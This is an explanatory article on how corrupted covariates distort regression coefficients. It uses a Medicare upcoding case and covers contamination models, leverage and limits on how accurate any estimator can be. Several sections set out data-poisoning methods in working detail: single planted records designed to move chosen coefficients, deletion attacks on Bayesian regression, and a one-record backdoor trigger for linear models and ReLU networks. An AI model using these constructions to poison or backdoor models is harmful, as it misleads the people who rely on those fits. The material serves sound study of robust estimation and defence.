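# Corrupted covariates in regression: what rank-based and doubly robust estimators protect against

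## What is a corrupted covariate, and how is robustness measured?

Regression methods predict one quantity, the response, from others, the covariates. For example, a health insurer may predict a patient's costs for next year from age, sex and diagnoses. Fitting a regression to past records gives each covariate a coefficient, the amount the predicted response changes when that covariate goes up by one unit. A covariate is corrupted if its recorded value differs from the true one, which may happen because of a typing error, a faulty instrument or a person who gains from the wrong value. Since the coefficients are calculated from the recorded values, corruption can change them and any price or policy based on them. Robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when part of the data is bad, took its modern form in the 1960s with the work of Peter Huber and Frank Hampel.

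### The linear model and a documented case

Write x_i for the list of d covariates in record i, and y_i for its response. The linear model assumes

y_i = x_i′β + noise_i,

where β is the list of coefficients and x_i′β is the sum of the covariates, each multiplied by its coefficient. Ordinary least squares (OLS), the standard fit, chooses the β that minimises the sum of squared residuals, a residual being the observed response minus the fitted one. The solution is

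β̂ = (Σ x_i x_i′)⁻¹ Σ x_i y_i.

Covariates and responses affect this formula differently. With one covariate and no constant term, it reduces to β̂ = Σ x_i y_i / Σ x_i². Adding c to a single response y_k changes the slope by c·x_k / Σ x_i², in proportion to c. Changing x_k changes both the numerator and the denominator, and the denominator depends on its square. If x_k grows without limit while y_k stays fixed, the slope tends to zero, whatever the other records contain. Someone who controls both x_k and y_k can give the slope any value. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats both bad covariates and bad responses as able to bias least squares without bound.

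Misreporting a covariate can be profitable in Medicare, the American public health insurance for older and disabled people. Private plans in its Medicare Advantage branch receive a fixed monthly sum per member from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). *Improving the accuracy of Medicare Advantage payments* (2022), by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, explains that CMS adjusts this sum with a regression. The regression predicts a member's cost in the following year from covariates that include age, sex and medical conditions. CMS adds up the coefficients that apply to a member and divides the total by the national average cost to get a risk score. A score of 1.65 means an expected cost 65 percent above average. An extra diagnosis on the file can therefore raise the payment even if the patient doesn't have the disease.

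In August 2026 The Villages Health System, a provider group in Florida, agreed to a $541.5 million settlement. According to *The Villages Health System LLC Agrees to $541.5M Settlement* (2026), a notice from the health department's inspector general (HHS-OIG), the group itself disclosed the allegations that it had caused the submission of false diagnosis codes to increase its payments. Central Florida Public Media's *The Villages Health’s $541 million settlement highlights the cost of ‘upcoding’* (2026) reports that the group went back into patients' files months later and added diagnoses. The insurer Aetna agreed in the same year to pay $117.7 million over comparable allegations, with no finding of liability. Some of the codes at issue in the Department of Justice's *Aetna Agrees to Pay $117.7 Million to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* recorded morbid obesity in members whose measured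 body mass index was inconsistent with it. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) attributes a projected $22 billion of 2026 payments to more intensive coding of diagnoses in private plans. Fraud is only one cause of that coding; more thorough documentation is another, and the available data are often not enough to separate them.

These false codes change what CMS pays, but not the coefficients in its formula. CMS fits the formula to the claims of patients in traditional Medicare, outside the private plans, and under its *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), the coefficients for 2027 still come from that programme's 2018 diagnoses and 2019 costs. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, distinguish more generally between distributional shift and contamination. A distributional shift occurs after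 the analyst has fitted the model, when new records differ from the old ones, and the sensible response is to guard in advance against the worst case. Contamination is already in the data when the analyst starts, and the task is to undo it.

Policy determines which side of that line the diagnosis codes fall on. CMS (2024) told Congress that it was exploring a formula fitted to the private plans' own records. A separate programme moves money between insurers within each state's insurance markets. Its coefficients, given in CMS's *2026 benefit year final HHS risk adjustment model coefficients* (2025), already come from data on the insurers' enrollees, so a misreported diagnosis could affect the fitted coefficients. Guidance from CMS (2025) makes each insurer responsible for the accuracy of the data it submits.

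A corrupted covariate would have a different effect from an outlying response. MedPAC gives a simplified example of an outlying response: a 75-year-old with four conditions and real costs of $1.5 million joins the data, and the fit spreads that sum over five coefficients at about $300,000 each. If 10,000 other patients have one of the conditions, at an average cost of $3,000, its coefficient rises to about $3,030. If instead 1,000 people who do not have the condition, and who cost nothing extra, receive its code, the average falls to about $2,730 on the same simplified accounting, and CMS would underpay for everyone who really has the condition. Methods that look for extreme values could flag the $1.5 million cost, which is an outlier but is correct. They would miss the false codes, because each is an ordinary 1 in a column of zeros and ones.

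### Kinds of corruption

Robustness claims mean little without a definition of what the adversary may do. Most definitions in use limit the fraction of bad records to ε, the corruption rate, but not how bad those records can be.

In Huber contamination, each record is drawn from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the true distribution, Q is an arbitrary distribution, and ε is the probability that a record comes from Q. The adversary picks Q without knowing which honest records the analyst will draw. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) notes that this adversary can only add outliers. Invented patients and fake customer accounts fit this model because the honest records all remain in the data. Adding m records to n honest ones gives a corruption rate of m/(n + m).

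Under strong contamination, the adversary reads all n of the analyst's honest records and then replaces up to εn of them with anything at all. Adil and colleagues define this for regression by requiring that at least (1 − ε)n of the pairs (x_i, y_i) stay unchanged, and they assume nothing about the rest. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) distinguishes two advantages this adversary has over Huber's: it sees the sample before acting, and it can remove honest records as well as add false ones. Seeing the sample matters less than one might expect, because *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves that Huber's model is equivalent to a version with a fully informed adversary, provided the analyst may collect a larger sample. Removal is a real gain, because deleting the most informative honest records does damage that adding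 records cannot exactly copy. The same work also treats an adversary who may change the responses in a fraction of records but not the inputs. Upcoding is the reverse case, since the responses (bills) are genuine and the inputs (codes) are false.

Cellwise corruption drops the idea that a record is either good or bad as a whole. The data form a table with a row for each record and a column for each variable, and single cells go wrong. The obesity codes in the Aetna case are of this type: one entry is suspect, and the body mass index beside it may be perfectly accurate. Alqallaf and colleagues introduced the model in *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data* (2009). If each cell is bad with probability ε, independently of the others, the share of rows with at least one bad cell is, in the notation of *Challenges of cellwise outliers* (2023),

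1 − (1 − ε)^d.

With 20 covariates and 5 percent of cells corrupted independently, about 64 percent of rows (1 − 0.95²⁰) contain at least one bad cell. Classical robust methods need at least half of the rows to be entirely clean. At a 5 percent corruption rate, the clean share drops below half once there are 14 columns, and at 1 percent it does so at 69 columns. *Cellwise Outliers* (2026) gives an example with 15 rows and 10 columns in which 22 bad cells, about 15 percent, leave only 4 rows clean. Dropping every affected row in the 20-covariate example would discard 64 percent of the table to remove the 5 percent of cells that are bad.

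Each column is still 95 percent clean, so the median of any one column remains reliable. But regression uses x_i′β, which combines all the columns, so one bad cell corrupts the sum for its row. The share of bad rows depends on whether the bad cells occur independently. If they all fall in the same rows, 5 percent bad cells means 5 percent bad rows, which is the older problem of row contamination. Real misreporting probably falls between independence and complete clustering, since a provider who adds codes is likely to add several to the same patient.

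A bounded perturbation limits the size of each error rather than the number of corrupted records. Every covariate value in the table may be wrong, but none by more than a small amount δ, so that |x̃_ij − x_ij| ≤ δ, where x̃ is the recorded value and x the true one. Rounding does this, and so do applicants who all misreport their income a little. The fraction of corrupted records, ε, may be 100 percent, which makes a guarantee stated in terms of ε worthless, but the harm may be slight if δ is small relative to the natural spread of the covariate.

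Random measurement error is the benchmark for corruption without an adversary. The recorded value is x̃ = x + u, where u has mean zero and is independent of both x and the noise in the response. This error biases OLS. With a single covariate and a constant term, the slope shrinks towards zero by the factor var(x) / (var(x) + var(u)), so an error with a quarter of the variance of x turns a true slope of 1 into 0.8. Collecting more records makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. The same random error in y would make the slope less precise without biasing it, because the error would simply add to the linear model's noise term. Unintentional errors are not always random. MedPAC notes that doctors in traditional Medicare may not report every diagnosis a patient has, so the data behind the CMS coefficients are probably missing some codes that nobody removed on purpose.

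### Four measures, with the mean and the median

The mean and the median are the simplest regression estimates. With a constant as the only covariate, OLS gives the mean of the responses, and minimising the sum of absolute residuals gives the median. For the integers from 1 to 9, both equal 5.

The influence function describes the effect of a very small share of records at one chosen point z. If T(F) is the value of the estimate for a population F, and Δ_z is a distribution concentrated at z, then

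IF(z) = lim [T((1 − t)F + tΔ_z) − T(F)] / t, as t falls to 0.

The influence function of the mean, for a bad record at z, is z minus the mean, which grows in size without limit as the record moves farther out. For the median, it takes only two values, plus or minus 1/(2f), where f is the density of the population at its median. For a standard normal population, these values are about ±1.25, and a bad record at 10 has the same effect as one at ten million.

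The influence function is a derivative, so it describes the effect of tiny amounts of contamination and cannot show when an estimate will collapse. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of altered records that can move the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean it is 1/n, or one in nine in the example, because a single altered value is enough, and it tends to zero as the sample grows. The median of the nine values stays between 1 and 9 unless at least five of them are altered. Its breakdown point is about one half in large samples, and no sensible estimate of a centre does better, because past that point the altered records can be mistaken for the genuine ones.

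In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) object that this measure is "very pessimistic" because it concerns only the most extreme failure. They ask how many records an adversary must alter to move an estimate by a given amount, and how far the estimate can move when m records change. In the example of nine values, replacing the lowest value with a huge one moves the median from 5 to 6. Replacing the two lowest moves it to 7, the three lowest to 8, and the four lowest to 9. An adversary who wants to shift the median by 3 therefore needs to alter only three records, rather than the five needed to move it without limit.

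This matters for someone like an upcoder, who isn't trying to drive anything to infinity. MedPAC's $22 billion comes from risk scores only about 4 percent higher than the same members would have had in traditional Medicare. Ke and Avella Medina derive formulas for location and scale estimates on a single variable and for tests built from them, but the same question applies to regression coefficients.

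Worst-case bias is the largest error that a corruption rate ε can cause in an estimate, even with unlimited data. For the mean, it is infinite at every ε above zero. For the median, it is finite at ε = 10 percent, and its size depends on what the adversary can do. If the clean population is standard normal, Huber's adversary, who only adds records, can move the median to the clean distribution's 55.6th percentile (because 0.9 × 0.556 = 0.5), an error of about 0.14. The influence function gives an approximation of 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.125. An adversary who replaces records can delete the lowest tenth and put the replacements at the top, which moves the median to the 60th percentile, an error of about 0.25.

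In regression, each coefficient has its own error, so the errors need to be summarized in a single number. Adil and colleagues use the square root of (β̂ − β)′Σ(β̂ − β), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the clean covariates. If the covariates are centred at zero, this equals the typical (root-mean-square) difference between predictions from the estimated and true coefficients on clean records. The summary can be small even when a particular coefficient is far off, if its covariate hardly varies or nearly duplicates another.

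Robust estimators are usually less precise than standard ones on clean data, and efficiency measures this loss. An estimator's efficiency is the variance of a standard estimator, usually OLS, divided by its own variance when the data are clean. For normal data, the median's efficiency relative to the mean is 2/π, about 64 percent, so the median of 100 records is roughly as precise as the mean of 64. Efficiency also depends on the distribution of the noise. If the responses follow the double exponential distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, the median is twice as efficient as the mean in large samples, even without corruption.

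### Two meanings of "robust"

All of these measures except efficiency concern resistance to bad data. Statisticians also call a method robust if it tolerates a wrong model, meaning that its answer stays correct when some assumption about how the uncorrupted data arose is false. A method can have one of these properties without the other. The mean of a random sample converges on the population mean whatever the shape of the distribution, so long as that mean exists, but a single bad record can ruin it. The median withstands nearly half the records being false, but it is a good estimate of the mean only under an assumption such as symmetry. Medical costs, for example, are heavily skewed, with a few patients accounting for much of the spending, so an insurer that paid the median cost per patient would fall far short of the total bill.

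The two properties overlap a little. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* adopts the term "contamination-robust" to prevent confusion, but points out that strong contamination also covers a true distribution that differs slightly from the assumed one, by at most a fraction ε of the probability. This does not cover a straight line fitted to a strongly curved relationship, because nearly every record is then off the model and no small ε can describe the difference.

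Rank-based methods are designed to resist bad data. They replace numbers with their positions in sorted order, so an enormous value counts only as the largest. Rank regression ranks the residuals, while the rank transform ranks the values of the variables themselves. Doubly robust methods are named for their tolerance of a wrong model. They estimate quantities such as the average effect of a treatment by combining a prediction of the outcome with a model of who receives the treatment or whose outcome is recorded. With enough data, they reach the right answer if either model is correct.

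## How can corrupted covariates distort a regression coefficient?

An adversary who can add a single record with any values can change an OLS coefficient by any amount. Small errors in every record can also distort the coefficient, as can carefully choosing which genuine records to omit.

### One planted record

Suppose an analyst has n honest records with the OLS estimate β̂₀, and an adversary adds one record with covariates x₀ and response y₀. Write A for (Σ x_i x_i′)⁻¹, summed over the honest records. Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, use a standard identity for updating a matrix inverse to obtain the new estimate:

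β̂ = β̂₀ + A x₀ (y₀ − x₀′β̂₀) / (1 + x₀′A x₀).

The term y₀ − x₀′β̂₀ is the planted record's residual from the regression fitted to the uncorrupted records. If this residual is zero, adding the record leaves the coefficients unchanged, however extreme its covariates are.

Now let the adversary place the record far out in some direction u, at x₀ = s·u, with the response y₀ = s·c. The formula becomes

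β̂ = β̂₀ + A u (c − u′β̂₀) × s² / (1 + s² u′A u).

As s grows, the last factor tends to 1/(u′A u), and multiplying both sides by u′ gives u′β̂ = c in the limit. The adversary can therefore make the estimate satisfy this equation for any c, and the uncorrupted records only determine which of its many solutions OLS gives. If the response stays at an ordinary value while s grows, y₀/s shrinks to zero and the equation becomes u′β = 0. The planted record has this effect because OLS minimizes the sum of squared residuals, to which the record adds s²(c − u′β)². When s is large, even a small departure from the equation increases that sum more than a bad fit to all the uncorrupted records does.

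For example, take 100 honest records with two uncorrelated covariates, each with mean zero and variance one, and suppose that the honest estimate equals the true β = (2, 1). A is then the identity matrix divided by 100. The adversary adds one record at (21.2, 21.2) with a response of zero. The honest fit predicts 63.6 for it, so its residual is −63.6. The product A x₀ is (0.212, 0.212), and x₀′A x₀ is 8.99. Each coefficient therefore changes by

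0.212 × (−63.6) / 9.99 = −1.35,

and the estimate becomes about (0.65, −0.35). One record in 101 has turned a positive effect into a negative one. If the noise has variance one, each honest coefficient has a standard error of 0.1, so the shift is more than 13 standard errors. The response of zero is the most ordinary value in the data. Only the covariates are unusual, and an accident could produce them: an income typed in pence instead of pounds is a hundred times too large.

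### Leverage

Leverage measures how far a record's covariates lie from the rest, allowing for the spread and correlation of the data. For the planted record it is

h = x₀′A x₀ / (1 + x₀′A x₀).

Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all the records add up to the number of coefficients. The average leverage in the example is therefore 2/101, or about 0.02, while the planted record has a leverage of 0.90. If that record were infinitely far out, the estimate would be (0.5, −0.5), a shift of 1.5 in each coefficient. At (21.2, 21.2), the record produces 90 percent of that shift, a share equal to its leverage.

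High leverage also makes a corrupted record harder to detect, because refitting with the record included multiplies its residual by 1 − h. The planted record's residual goes from −63.6 to −6.4. If the record were at (212, 212), its residual after the refit would be −0.7, smaller in magnitude than the noise in a typical uncorrupted record. An analyst looking for large residuals would find nothing wrong with that record, while the uncorrupted records would fit worse than before.

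A leverage check would find it, but leverage depends only on the covariates and cannot distinguish a false record from a valuable one. A correct record at (21.2, 21.2) with a response near 63.6 has the same leverage of 0.90, and it makes the estimate of β₁ + β₂ about ten times less variable. Planted records can also mask one another, since ten identical ones have a leverage of at most 0.1 each. A record can have high leverage without containing an extreme value. In a regression on a constant and one diagnosis code that only five patients have, each of the five has a leverage of one fifth, though the entry is an ordinary 1. A few false entries for a rare disease can therefore change its coefficient much more than the same number for a common one.

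### Losses that grow more slowly than the square

Since squaring gives the planted record its force, an obvious remedy is a loss that grows more slowly. Least absolute deviations minimises the sum of |residual|. Huber's loss is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones. For all of these methods, the fitted coefficients solve an equation of the form

Σ x_i ψ(residual_i) = 0,

where ψ is the residual itself for OLS, its sign for least absolute deviations, and the residual cut off at ±k for Huber's loss. Cutting off ψ limits what a wild response can do. If a record has ordinary covariates, a response of a million counts no more than a response of a hundred. But x_i multiplies ψ, and nothing limits x_i.

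Least absolute deviations also fails, but at a larger s. The planted record adds s·|c − u′β| to the total loss, and this term grows without limit as s increases for any β that violates u′β = c. The table continues the example with normal covariates and standard normal noise. For least absolute deviations, it uses the expected loss of the uncorrupted records instead of their actual loss.

| Planted record, response 0 | Leverage | OLS estimate | Least absolute deviations |
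|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 0.67 | (1.00, 0.00) | (1.87, 0.87) |
| (21.2, 21.2) | 0.90 | (0.65, −0.35) | (1.71, 0.71) |
| (40, 40) | 0.97 | (0.55, −0.45) | (1.29, 0.29) |
| (60, 60) | 0.99 | (0.52, −0.48) | (0.50, −0.50) |

At (60, 60), least absolute deviations does slightly worse than OLS because it fits the planted record exactly. Huber's loss with the usual cut-off fails at about the same distance. A single record can thus ruin any of these estimators, and the breakdown point of each tends to zero as the sample grows.

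Least absolute deviations may still protect better in practice, because a planted record must lie farther out to flip a coefficient's sign. That distance grows in proportion to the number of uncorrupted records, whereas for OLS it grows with the square root of that number. With 10,000 uncorrupted records, a planted record flips the sign of the second coefficient once it lies beyond (100, 100) under OLS, compared with about (4,600, 4,600) under least absolute deviations. Values that large are impossible for a covariate with a natural limit, such as age, but possible for income or web traffic.

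### Records designed for one coefficient

The record at (21.2, 21.2) was a crude choice. An adversary who knows the data can reach any target b exactly, because b is the OLS solution whenever

Σ x_i (y_i − x_i′b) + x₀ (y₀ − x₀′b) = 0.

The first sum is a fixed vector, so the adversary can point x₀ along it and then set y₀ so that the two terms cancel. In the example, a record at (−10, 10) with a response of 20 changes the coefficients from (2, 1) to (1, 2). *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) credits this construction to Lê-Nguyên Hoang, who applied it to linear and logistic regression in 2024.

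Four years earlier, Li, Lai and Cui had capped the length of the vector (x₀, y₀) at η and looked for the record that moves one chosen coefficient the furthest. This means minimizing a ratio of two quadratic functions, a problem that can be rewritten in a form with an explicit solution. The record at (21.2, 21.2) has length 30. For the same length, their formula gives a record near (5.3, 12.9) with a response of about −26.5, and the estimate becomes (1.10, −1.19). The second coefficient falls by 2.19 instead of 1.35, although the covariates are less extreme and the leverage is only 0.66. The same method of attack works on ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients to OLS, but with a different matrix A. In a linear model with no interactions, an estimated treatment effect is also a coefficient, so the same calculation applies to it.

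One test of the attack used 536 daily records from 2009 to 2011 to predict the Istanbul Stock Exchange's return from those of seven international stock indices. Adding one designed record of length 0.2 lowered the fourth coefficient far more than the best of 10,000 random records of that length. If the returns are fractions, this length corresponds to moves of about 7 percent in all eight series on one day, which is rare but not absurd. The attack also changed the sixth and seventh coefficients substantially, which an analyst might notice. A second version therefore penalises changes to the other coefficients. With the length limit raised to 1, it brought the sixth coefficient to zero and left the rest almost unchanged. But a record of that length implies moves of about 35 percent in every series, which a simple range check would catch.

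These attacks assume an adversary who has read every record. Peinemann and colleagues show that an adversary who knows much less can do a different kind of harm by planting one record. This adversary wants a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the fitted model return a chosen prediction whenever someone adds it to an input. For linear regression, the adversary needs to know the number of records, a bound on the size of their covariates, the range of the predictions and the settings of the fit, and must be able to query the finished model. The adversary draws a direction u at random, plants one record with a long covariate vector along u, and gives that record the response they want to trigger later. With many covariates, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most honest records, so few of them offset the planted record's effect.

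If the honest records do not vary along u, as when a column always holds the same value, the other predictions do not change. Peinemann and colleagues tried the attack on two regression data sets of about 2,000 training records each. One is used to predict motor impairment in Parkinson's patients from 19 covariates, mostly voice measurements, and the other to predict the age of abalone from eight covariates. In both, one planted record was enough for the attack to succeed, and it had little effect on the error for ordinary inputs. In the Parkinson's data, the planted record was no longer than the longest honest one, so a check on length alone would have missed it. They did not study whether more careful outlier checks would detect it.

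### Random error and attenuation

Random measurement error biases regression coefficients in a predictable way. With one covariate x, adding an independent error e shrinks the OLS slope from β to β·var(x) / (var(x) + var(e)), an effect called attenuation. The slope is the covariance of the covariate and the response divided by the variance of the covariate, and the error leaves the covariance unchanged but adds var(e) to the variance. Using a loss that grows more slowly than squared error does not help, because the errors are spread over all the records and none of them needs to be an outlier. If x, e and the noise are all normal, least absolute deviations converges to the same attenuated slope.

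With several covariates, the error in one also biases the coefficients of the others. Take two covariates with variance one and correlation ρ, and let only the first contain an error, of variance v. OLS then tends to

b₁ = λβ₁ and b₂ = β₂ + ρ(1 − λ)β₁, where λ = (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² + v).

The accurately measured covariate, x₂, picks up part of the effect of the mismeasured one, x₁, because it partly substitutes for it. If their correlation ρ is zero, the error in x₁ does not distort the coefficient on x₂. A stronger correlation shifts more of x₁'s effect to that coefficient. It also lowers λ, which depends on the size of the error relative to the part of x₁ that x₂ does not predict, because that part shrinks as the correlation grows.

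With β = (2, 1), v = 0.25 and ρ = 0.6, the estimates tend to (1.44, 1.34). If the second covariate had no effect, its estimate would still tend to 0.34. With ρ = −0.8 and an error as variable as the covariate (v = 1), the estimates tend to (0.53, −0.18). The second coefficient then has the wrong sign, even though every value of the second covariate is correct and nobody has tampered with the data. The rule that measurement error only makes effects look smaller therefore holds for a single covariate with independent error, but not for multiple regression.

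Covariates coded 0 or 1 do not fit this model exactly, because a true 1 can only be recorded too low and a true 0 only too high. If the mistakes are unrelated to the response once the true value is known, a similar formula holds, with the slope multiplied by the share of recorded 1s that are correct minus the share of recorded 0s that should have been 1s. In the earlier example of false diagnosis codes, this factor is 10/11.

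### Small errors chosen on purpose

Small changes to every covariate value can distort the slope more when an adversary chooses them than when they are random, because the adversary can make them depend on the response. Suppose that x and y are independent and standard normal, so the true slope is zero. The adversary raises x by 0.1 wherever y is positive and lowers it by 0.1 wherever y is negative. The estimated slope then tends to 0.08, whereas with random errors of the same size it would tend to zero. With 10,000 records, 0.08 is about eight standard errors.

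Many covariates make this much worse because the small signals add up. If 100 independent covariates, none of them related to y, are all corrupted this way, the regression explains 32 percent of the variance of y even with unlimited data, although no value has moved by more than a tenth of a standard deviation.

The adversary can also exploit covariates that nearly duplicate each other. Suppose two covariates have variance one and correlation 0.99, and the estimates from the uncorrupted data are (2, 1). The adversary moves each record's two values towards their average, closing 90 percent of the gap. A typical value changes by only about 0.06 standard deviations. But because the gap is now a tenth as wide, its coefficient must be ten times as large to fit the same responses, and the estimates become (6.5, −3.5). The residuals do not change, so inspecting them cannot reveal the attack. The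 attack distorts the coefficients in the same way under least absolute deviations or any other method that chooses them by minimising a function of the residuals.

Li, Lai and Cui prove that an adversary can make a coefficient arbitrarily large with a rank-one change, which moves every record along the same line by an amount that may differ between records. This is possible if the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes, may reach the smallest singular value of the covariate table. That value measures how much the covariates vary in the direction where they vary least. For 100 records with a correlation of 0.99, the typical change needed is 0.1 standard deviations per record, compared with 1 standard deviation when the covariates are uncorrelated.

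A limit on the size of each change often reflects the risk that a larger one would be discovered. Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025), in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, describe a homeowner who lives 4 km from a train station and wants a higher valuation. Claiming to live next to the station would be easy to disprove, but claiming a slightly shorter distance may go unnoticed. In their setting, the homeowner lies after the model has been fitted, so the lie changes that home's valuation but doesn't affect the coefficients.

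Much of the work on bounded changes concerns sparse regression, which aims to find the few coefficients that are not zero. The standard method, LASSO, adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients to the sum of squares, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection*, attacked it by calculating how each coefficient responds to each entry of the data, then changing the entries step by step within a limit on the total change. Their main test used 60 samples of gasoline, with light measurements at 401 wavelengths as covariates and the octane rating as the response. The attack reduced the share of variance that the fit explained in held-out samples from 97.9 percent to 69.4 percent. It suppressed two important coefficients and gave weight to two wavelengths whose coefficients LASSO had set to zero.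 Because the attack changed the octane ratings as well as the covariates, the fall does not measure the effect of corrupted covariates alone. In a separate simulation with 30 records and 50 covariates, changing the covariates achieved slightly more of the adversary's aim than changing the responses under the same limit.

In *Is Ordered Weighted ℓ1 Regularized Regression Robust to Adversarial Perturbation?*, Chen, Vinzamuri and Liu (2018) earlier attacked a related method that gives similar coefficients to correlated covariates. With 50 simulated records and 100 covariates, small changes to the responses alone made the method group the wrong covariates together. So clean covariates don't guarantee a stable fit when covariates outnumber records.

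*A Theoretical Study of The Effects of Adversarial Attacks on Sparse Regression* (Maurya and Honorio, 2022) examines when LASSO still identifies the relevant covariates if covariates are corrupted and the errors in a record can depend on its true covariates. With k relevant covariates out of p, the classical guarantee for clean covariates needs a number of records proportional to k log p. The paper's guarantee needs a number proportional to k² log p, which for 20 relevant covariates is 20 times as many, apart from constants. That many records is sufficient, but the result does not prove that an adversary can make so many necessary. For normally distributed errors, the guarantee again needs only a number proportional to k log p.

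They also found that an adversary can make the task harder by altering covariates that have no effect on the response, since these may then appear relevant. The error bound includes a term that depends on how the errors vary together with the covariates, and collecting more records does not reduce it. The analyst may therefore miss a relevant coefficient that is small compared with this term, even with unlimited data. These results are about LASSO, not the accuracy that any estimator could reach.

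### Choosing which records and columns to include

Strong contamination also allows an adversary to remove honest records, which can distort a coefficient without adding any false values. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) studies an adversary who can only delete or duplicate the records used in a Bayesian regression, which combines data with prior assumptions to give a probability distribution for each coefficient. In a simulation with 100 records and one covariate, the adversary tried to bring the slope to zero by deleting or duplicating high-leverage records. Changing 20 percent of the records was enough to make the resulting distribution overlap substantially with the adversary's target.

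In *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026) let the adversary target a single coefficient. They modelled zinc concentration in 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse. The coefficient for whether a site floods often was 0.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.18 to 0.66. A regulator might cite this as a reason to restrict building on flood-prone land, and a developer might want it to disappear. Deleting 20 chosen sites reduced the coefficient to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30.

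The adversary deleted both frequently and less frequently flooded sites along the river, not just obvious candidates such as frequently flooded sites with very high zinc. This worked much better than deleting the 20 sites that individually gave the most support to a flooding effect. All the remaining records were genuine, so no check for false or extreme values could have exposed the attack. However, the adversary deleted 13 percent of the data and knew the full dataset and the regulator's model.

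An attack on one coefficient can also change the coefficient of a correlated covariate. In a simulation by Naveiro and colleagues with 200 records and two covariates with a correlation of 0.8, the adversary used up to 100 deletions or duplications of records to bring the first coefficient from about 2 to zero. The second, untargeted coefficient went from about −0.8 to 0.7. Far fewer deletions can change a decision. In a survey of radon in 919 Minnesota homes, removing seven homes in other counties lowered the expected health cost for a new home in Lake County from about $2,188 to $1,976. Remediation cost $2,000, so the recommended action changed from treating the home to doing nothing. Naveiro and colleagues had picked a county where the decision was already close.

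An analyst can also manipulate a coefficient by choosing which covariates to include. *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data* (2026) considers an analyst who searches a large pool of extra variables for one that reverses the signs of chosen coefficients. Adding a variable V to an OLS fit changes the coefficient of x_j from β̂_j to β̂_j − α̂γ_j, where α̂ is the coefficient of V in the new fit and γ_j is the coefficient of x_j in a regression of V on the original covariates. A positive β̂_j becomes negative when α̂γ_j exceeds it. The responses and the original covariates fully determine which variables would have this effect, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one. Selection methods that would find the truly relevant variables given unlimited data offer little protection in a finite sample.

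## How accurate can any estimator be when covariates are corrupted?

Most of the attacks described so far work against a particular method, usually OLS or LASSO, and a better method might resist them. But some of the damage is unavoidable, because an adversary can make data generated with one value of β look exactly like data generated with another. No estimator can then identify the correct value, even with unlimited records and computing time.

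### Why the corruption rate must stay below one half

Suppose half of a data set is genuine and follows a line with slope 2. An adversary has invented the other half, with realistic covariates and noise, to follow a line with slope −50. The data would look the same if the true slope were −50 and the invented records had slope 2. Any estimator gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 26 in one of them. The adversary can choose any number instead of −50, so the error has no upper limit.

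When genuine records are in the minority, an analyst can at best produce a short list of candidate coefficients that includes a nearly correct one. If a quarter of the records are genuine, the adversary can plant three other lines, so the list needs at least four entries. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression*, give evidence that even finding such a list takes a lot of computation. When a share α of the records is genuine, the computation required by the methods they consider grows as the number of covariates raised to a power that is a polynomial in 1/α.

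### Two slopes that produce the same data

At lower corruption rates the adversary cannot invent a whole rival population, but can still blur the difference between two nearby slopes. Let P₁ and P₂ be the distributions of a genuine record (x, y) under the slopes β₁ and β₂. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If this distance is at most ε/(1 − ε), there are contaminating distributions Q₁ and Q₂ for which

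(1 − ε)P₁ + εQ₁ = (1 − ε)P₂ + εQ₂.

When the distance is exactly ε/(1 − ε), Q₁ contains only records that are more likely under P₂ than under P₁, weighted by the difference between the two densities. Q₂ is defined the same way with P₁ and P₂ swapped. Both mixtures then have a density equal to 1 − ε times the larger of the two original densities. At ε = 1/2 the permitted distance is 1, so the adversary can make any two slopes indistinguishable, as in the example above.

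For a single standard normal covariate and normal noise with standard deviation σ, the distance is easy to calculate. If the slopes differ by a small amount Δ, the two distributions of the response at a given x have means Δ|x| apart, and their total variation distance is about Δ|x| / (σ√(2π)). The average of |x| is √(2/π), so the distance between P₁ and P₂ is about Δ/(πσ). Setting this equal to ε/(1 − ε) gives

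Δ ≈ πσε / (1 − ε).

At a corruption rate of ε = 0.05, slopes 0.165σ apart are indistinguishable. The best an estimator can do is return the midpoint, which is off by about 0.08σ however large the sample. This minimum error is exactly σ·tan(πε / (2(1 − ε))), which is 0.18σ at a corruption rate of 10 percent, 0.41σ at 20 percent and σ at one third. On clean data, the standard error of OLS falls to 0.08σ at about 150 records. In any larger sample, 5 percent corruption can cause more error than sampling noise.

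The planted records in this construction are not outliers. Their covariates average about 1.25 in absolute value, compared with 0.80 for genuine records. They make up about 6 percent of the records at |x| = 1 and 16 percent at |x| = 3, but almost none of those near zero, where the two slopes predict nearly the same response.

These figures are for Huber's adversary, who only adds records. An adversary who replaces records can shift both populations toward each other until they are identical, which raises the unavoidable error at 5 percent corruption to about 0.16σ.

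### The best possible rate

With d covariates, the smallest error that any estimator can guarantee is, apart from constants,

σ(√(d/n) + ε).

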